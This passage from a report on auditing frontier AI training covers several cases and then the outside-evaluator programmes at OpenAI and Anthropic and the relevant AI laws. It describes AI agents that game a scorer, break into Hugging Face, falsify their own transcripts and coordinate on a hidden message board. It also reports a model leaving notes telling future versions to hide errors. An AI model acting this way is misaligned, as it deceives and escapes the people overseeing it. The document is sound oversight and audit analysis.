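These errors can also affect the history of later models. Both companies have used text written by older models to train newer ones, so a newer model could learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if graders never saw that reasoning. A lineage graph of weights alone would not show this connection, so the auditor also needs an edge from each model that wrote training data to the dataset it helped create.

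### The ByteDance intern

In ByteDance's case, the company suspected an insider and wanted to expose him. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged its work on language models. ByteDance replied that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a project, Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

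ByteDance then sued him in Beijing. It claimed he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It said the tampering had disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but hadn't affected official projects or other business. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the Haidian District People's Court accepted the case. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit.

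These are one party's claims, and a court's decision to hear a case doesn't confirm them. To check them, an outsider would want the code history for June and July, the files that the affected jobs loaded, and the access logs for the intern's account. Without those records, it's hard to know how ByteDance identified him or whether anyone else could have made the changes.

The extent of the damage is also in dispute. According to eWeek, some people claimed the intern had tampered with thousands of chips and caused more than $10 million in losses, which ByteDance denied in a statement to the BBC. Scheduler records could help settle the dispute. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its accounts, $10 million would pay for 5 million GPU-hours, or about 3,400 chips running throughout June and July. The $1.1 million that ByteDance sought would pay for about 550,000 GPU-hours, or 376 chips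 over the same period. The comparison is rough because damages can include much more than lost computing time.

If ByteDance's account is right, the case shows that an intern could interfere with training for weeks. It is weaker evidence about how soon a company would notice a hidden loyalty. Sabotage makes experiments go wrong, which gives colleagues a reason to investigate, but a secret fine-tuning job might not affect anyone else's work.

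### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Outsiders tried and failed to reproduce the results, and he apologised five days later for getting ahead of himself, according to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

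The dispute was partly about which model people were testing. They could download a set of weights or send questions to a version hosted online, and some users suspected that these were different models. The hosted version sometimes gave replies that seemed to mention Claude, Anthropic's model, which made some people suspect that the service was passing questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own.

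Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, he agreed that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible, but denied that the service had used Claude or filtered words from its replies. He also said that the hosted version ran on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers at the time. Shumer therefore couldn't have checked his public claims from his own records, and an audit would have needed to cover Glaive as well as Shumer's company.

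The failed replications showed that the model did not perform as reported. In October, Shumer acknowledged that it "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). Outsiders could check its performance without training records by running the same benchmarks on the published weights.

They couldn't so easily settle what the hosted service had been running. A model that mentions Claude might be Claude, or it might have trained on text that Claude wrote. Glaive's server logs could have shown which was true, particularly if they recorded the hash of each model file loaded and any requests sent to outside services. The model artefacts that Chaudhary released with his post-mortem in October let others test the model he said he had trained, but they can't prove which weights the server had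 loaded in September.

The tests of descent described in the previous section could have identified a public parent model for the downloaded weights. They would not have explained the benchmark scores, because a model's reported performance can be false even when the account of its ancestry is accurate.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main activity began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. They studied agent logs rather than training records, but faced many of the problems a process auditor would face at a frontier developer.

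Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days they had planned. OpenAI gave them a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had built inside a software repository. It contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

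They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a specified weakness. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

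For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board's name. The two sets overlapped. The investigators say the new material substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

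To check whether the transcripts were complete, they also picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of that activity. A process auditor could adapt this test by picking random entries from the storage log and checking whether a declared job explains each one, although a random sample could still miss a single hidden job.

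### Logs that the suspects could change

The agents had tried to falsify the transcripts. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read them, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they found were small and easy to spot once someone looked at them, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

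The message board had a similar weakness. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. The investigators had seen no successful deletions in the transcripts, and partly for that reason they thought it unlikely that the agents had altered much. Daily hashes of the board, stored outside OpenAI, would have given the investigators stronger grounds for that conclusion.

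The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An auditor dating a checkpoint from incomplete logs could test their method the same way, on a few checkpoints whose dates are known from another source.

### AI models as investigators

Three people couldn't read this much material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 for each transcript. Their limit peaked at 400 million tokens a minute. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators couldn't check in full.

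Some of the mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

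GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators saw no sign of deception in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed it. This shows the risk of having a developer's own model audit the developer's work. Even so, the investigators thought a comparable investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

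### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained why they followed one another's requests, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't pursue this. They also couldn't question the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also removed from the published report some details of how it had trained and used that model.

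OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The report states that, except where noted, the removals included nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credit. They admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to the terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

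METR says investigators trying to find the causes of such an incident would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A more thorough inquiry would also need experiments that remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Searching the training data and running these experiments would extend the investigation from agent logs into the training history.

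### Accidents, sabotage and concealment

| Case | Likely cause | Evidence that decided the main question | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI | Accident, by the companies' own accounts | Records of what the graders received | What the models learned from it |
| ByteDance | Deliberate tampering, if the company's claims are true | The company's claims, which outsiders couldn't check | How it identified the intern, and how much damage he did |
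| Reflection 70B | Mistakes, by the developer's account | Outsiders' benchmark tests | What the hosted service had been running |
| Hugging Face attack | Deliberate actions by AI agents | The message board and agent transcripts | How training had produced the behaviour |

Only the ByteDance case involved an accusation that someone had secretly interfered with training, and the developer made that accusation. The Reflection dispute came closest to an accusation that a developer had misrepresented its model, but the evidence didn't show that anyone had hidden a training stage.

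These four cases give little evidence of how often developers hide training, because all of them became public when a company disclosed a problem or outsiders saw something go wrong. A successful secret fine-tuning job would probably lead to neither a disclosure nor a visible failure.

The grading errors show that a fault can last a long time even when nobody is hiding it. One error affected three Anthropic models, including 8% of the episodes for one of them. Redwood Research thinks someone who knew what to look for could have found it in a few hours. OpenAI found its smaller error after writing a program to look for that specific fault in every past run. An auditor could use a similar program to search for undeclared jobs, if the developer had kept accurate records of every job.

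## What may outside auditors see today, and what does the law require?

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies and examine some training records. The companies set the limits of that access, and the published terms don't guarantee access to the scheduler logs, storage logs and invoices that could reveal an undeclared job. European regulators can demand training documents and source code. US state laws mostly require developers to describe their own safety practices, although Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. No law or public contract appears to require a developer to declare that its list of training runs is complete.

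### From the finished model to the training run

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developer), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on the company's own controls, which nobody can assess by questioning the model.

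Public documents contain little about training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data. OpenAI's description of the data for o3 and o4-mini, two of its 2025 models, mentioned the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers, with no further detail. That description is too general for an auditor to compare with a data loader's count.

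On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. The promise raised the possibility that outsiders would routinely see training records. OpenAI had already accepted that such records can be evidence. In May, the glossary of its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) listed document review, interviews and process review among the things an assessment may be based on.

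### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four organisations whose staff will examine its models from inside the company. They are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Training records in the published terms |
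|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Code, datasets, intermediate checkpoints, reinforcement-learning attempts with their rewards, and records of training interventions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from selected training and test runs |
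| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a list |

OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. An assessor with all of these could check a lot about a declared run. The list doesn't include scheduler job records or storage access logs. Assessors might still get these on request, but without them they would have little chance of finding a run OpenAI hadn't declared.

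Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

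OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would do little harm in a search for one dishonest engineer, because the company would also want to hear from the witness. But if the leadership had ordered the hidden job, an employee who knew about it could not tell the assessors without the company being brought in first.

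Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, and Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can check. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post that quotes the terms at length, Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, and Apollo can say so if OpenAI declines to give one.

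Transluce has less time, only six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff who do the work. It pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused. An auditor of training records should do the same, so that readers know which records were withheld, such as one month's storage logs.

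Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce found a hidden loyalty in an internal model, it would therefore tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

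### Did training reward subversion?

Apollo's work at OpenAI includes the closest thing to a process audit in any of these agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. One of the four claims Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training did not incentivize subversion, meaning that it did not encourage models to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo's earlier work, listed on its *Scheming research* page, called for outsiders to assess training runs.

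Some evidence casts doubt on the claim. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. According to UA.News, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

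Testing the claim requires records of individual attempts. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Three solve it and score 1, and four fail and score 0. The remaining attempt disables the program that checks the answer and also scores 1. The average is 0.5, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.5, and training will make such cheating more likely. If the cheating had been detected and scored 0, the average would have been 0.375 and the advantage −0.375, so training would have discouraged it. An assessor who saw only the model's replies, without the rewards, couldn't tell the two cases apart.

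Apollo would also need the grader's code and instructions, and a record of the text that the grader received. The instructions alone are not enough, because in accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, graders read reasoning they shouldn't have seen. Supervised fine-tuning has no rewards, so Apollo would have to read the example conversations for behaviour the model might copy. The intervention records presumably show what staff changed during training, such as a new reward or a different mixture of data. With checkpoints from before and after each change, Apollo could run the same tests on both versions and see whether the model had become more inclined to subvert its developers.

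The agreed access covers most of this material, though UA.News says it includes the "available" reasoning traces, so some may be missing. The volume of material is a bigger problem. If Apollo examined 10,000 randomly chosen attempts and found no rewarded subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 30,000 cases in a run with 100 million attempts. Apollo will therefore have to use software to search for suspicious attempts as well as read a random sample.

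Even a thorough answer would apply only to the training that Apollo knew about. In the running example, it wouldn't cover the job that produced X.

The claim also excludes some secret loyalties by definition. OpenAI describes the question as whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A loyalty that an engineer installed without permission would do that, but one that the company's leaders installed for their own benefit might do exactly what they intended. An assessor who looked only for subversion would have no reason to report it.

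### The case that OpenAI retreated

Critics said these terms were much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages could help an auditor a good deal, because engineers who find an unfamiliar checkpoint or job may ask colleagues about it there long before anyone writes a report.

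METR's assignment is also "less expansive" than the alignment assessment it proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's footnote and the assessors' announcements support the magazine's complaint about the narrow scope.

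Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired in the autumn, had predicted something like this. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urged the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for limiting outside auditors. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't allow. After the November announcement, Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

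thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise, and adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work seems closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. They may both be right, since access to a sensitive checkpoint is valuable to someone studying that model, even though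 employees have far more.

Even an employee's level of access might not be enough for a process audit. A researcher at a large company may not be able to read the storage logs for another team's cluster or the invoices from a subsidiary's cloud provider. Leadership also decides what employees can see, so if leadership is the suspect, the auditor would still need to get records directly from outside the company.

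### Anthropic's programme and the right to publish

Anthropic has started to give METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

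If the last exclusion, "architecture", includes the number of parameters, METR couldn't check a declared run's compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND. It could still add up GPU-hours and look for unexplained jobs, because neither depends on the model's design. Comparing weights would be difficult, because a checkpoint's layout reveals much of the architecture.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR, at the highest level, has the broadest access under similar publication rules. Anthropic says it can't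 veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

These terms followed a dispute over who would control the evaluators' reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised editorial independence days later. But both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

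The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports.

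Training records are central to this conflict because much of what auditors need to check is what competitors would most like to know. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An auditor who traced all but 120,000 of a cluster's GPU-hours might therefore have to report that the accounts "substantially" balanced, without giving the totals. Readers couldn't tell whether the unexplained hours were enough for a fine-tuning job. As a compromise, the auditor could publish the number of unexplained hours but withhold the total.

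It is also unresolved who should pay auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will act as an evaluator, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Developers also choose their evaluators, so an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept the developer's list of runs without checking for missing ones.

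*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would suit a process audit because many logs expire within weeks, and an auditor who is already present could copy them first. The paper's priorities include monitoring AI agents inside the company, the permissions those agents have, and model alignment. They don't include checking that the developer has recorded all its training, though an audit of agents' permissions would cover some of the access logs used in such a check.

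### What regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers over training records. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and supply it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training methods and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the compute and time used for training. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover later adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

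Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention scheduler logs, but the Commission could request them under Article 91 if it needed them to check compliance. An auditor hired by the developer has none of these powers.

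The Act also contains the nearest thing to a duty of completeness, because the Commission can fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to such a request. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked for a list of every job that had read checkpoint S, a developer that left out the job behind X could face a fine, even if the omission was negligent rather than deliberate. But the duty applies only to replies, so a provider that is never asked for a list of jobs doesn't have to certify one. The general documentation describes how a model was trained but doesn't have to list every run.

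California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't require an outside audit or give auditors any right to logs, code or compute records. The framework must include how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised modification by insiders, which would include an engineer's secret fine-tuning job. The developer must also say how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it may not make materially false statements about how it follows the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

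New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and reports to the state, and does not require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 does require audits, but the version before the governor signed it left their scope largely to the contract. An auditor should therefore ask for the contract to include scheduler logs from every cluster.

| Rule | Who examines the developer | Access to logs, code or compute records |
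|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Compute totals and source code; logs if compliance depends on them |
| California SB 53 | The state, if it suspects a violation | No right for auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | The state | No right for auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor, from 2028 | Depends largely on the contract |
| White House accord | Evaluators who work with the company | Whatever the company agrees to |

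The last row refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both Anthropic and OpenAI present their programmes as part of that pledge. thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but doesn't mention Altman's promise of September 12, which required more of the company.

A lawsuit could uncover records that no auditor has the right to demand. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Parties to an American civil case can normally require each other to hand over relevant documents, and a court can enforce this. California might obtain training logs this way if it could show that they were relevant to its claims. But by then a scheduler or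 storage system may have deleted the entries from the months in question, unless OpenAI had already begun to preserve them.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Audits with such different access need different labels, or readers may mistake a six-week review for a full inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, covers time-limited audits of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

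Some reconstruction methods could fit lower on the scale. An auditor who accepts the developer's list of runs can replay a few segments in a short visit. A search for an undeclared stage belongs at AAL-4, because the auditor has to consider that the developer may have falsified the list. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months and depend on the company's selection of records, so they are much nearer the bottom of the scale.

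### A signed list of training runs

The PCAOB's rules require financial auditors to obtain a letter in which a company's executives state that they have made all financial records available and that no transactions are missing from the accounts. If the executives refuse to sign, the auditor can't give an unqualified opinion. The letter doesn't replace any other check, and fraudulent executives have signed many such letters.

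A developer could sign a similar letter about training. In the running example, the letter might state that the attached list includes every job that changed the weights of R or of any checkpoint R descends from. It should cover ordinary training, merges and adapters, whether the developer, a subsidiary or a contractor ran the job. It should also give the dates covered and name the storage systems that staff searched. Without these details, a developer could leave out X and later argue that the subsidiary's job was an experiment, not a training run.

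The letter's value depends on who is hiding the stage. Executives who didn't know about an engineer's secret job might sign in good faith and be wrong, but they would have a strong reason to check the logs first and might find a checkpoint that no recorded job had produced. Executives who had ordered the job would have to lie in writing, which would increase their legal risk and give any employee who knew the truth a specific false statement to report.

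OpenAI has already agreed to a procedure for attesting to individual facts that Apollo learns from OpenAI staff. That procedure could also cover a list of runs, and Apollo could report a refusal under its current terms.
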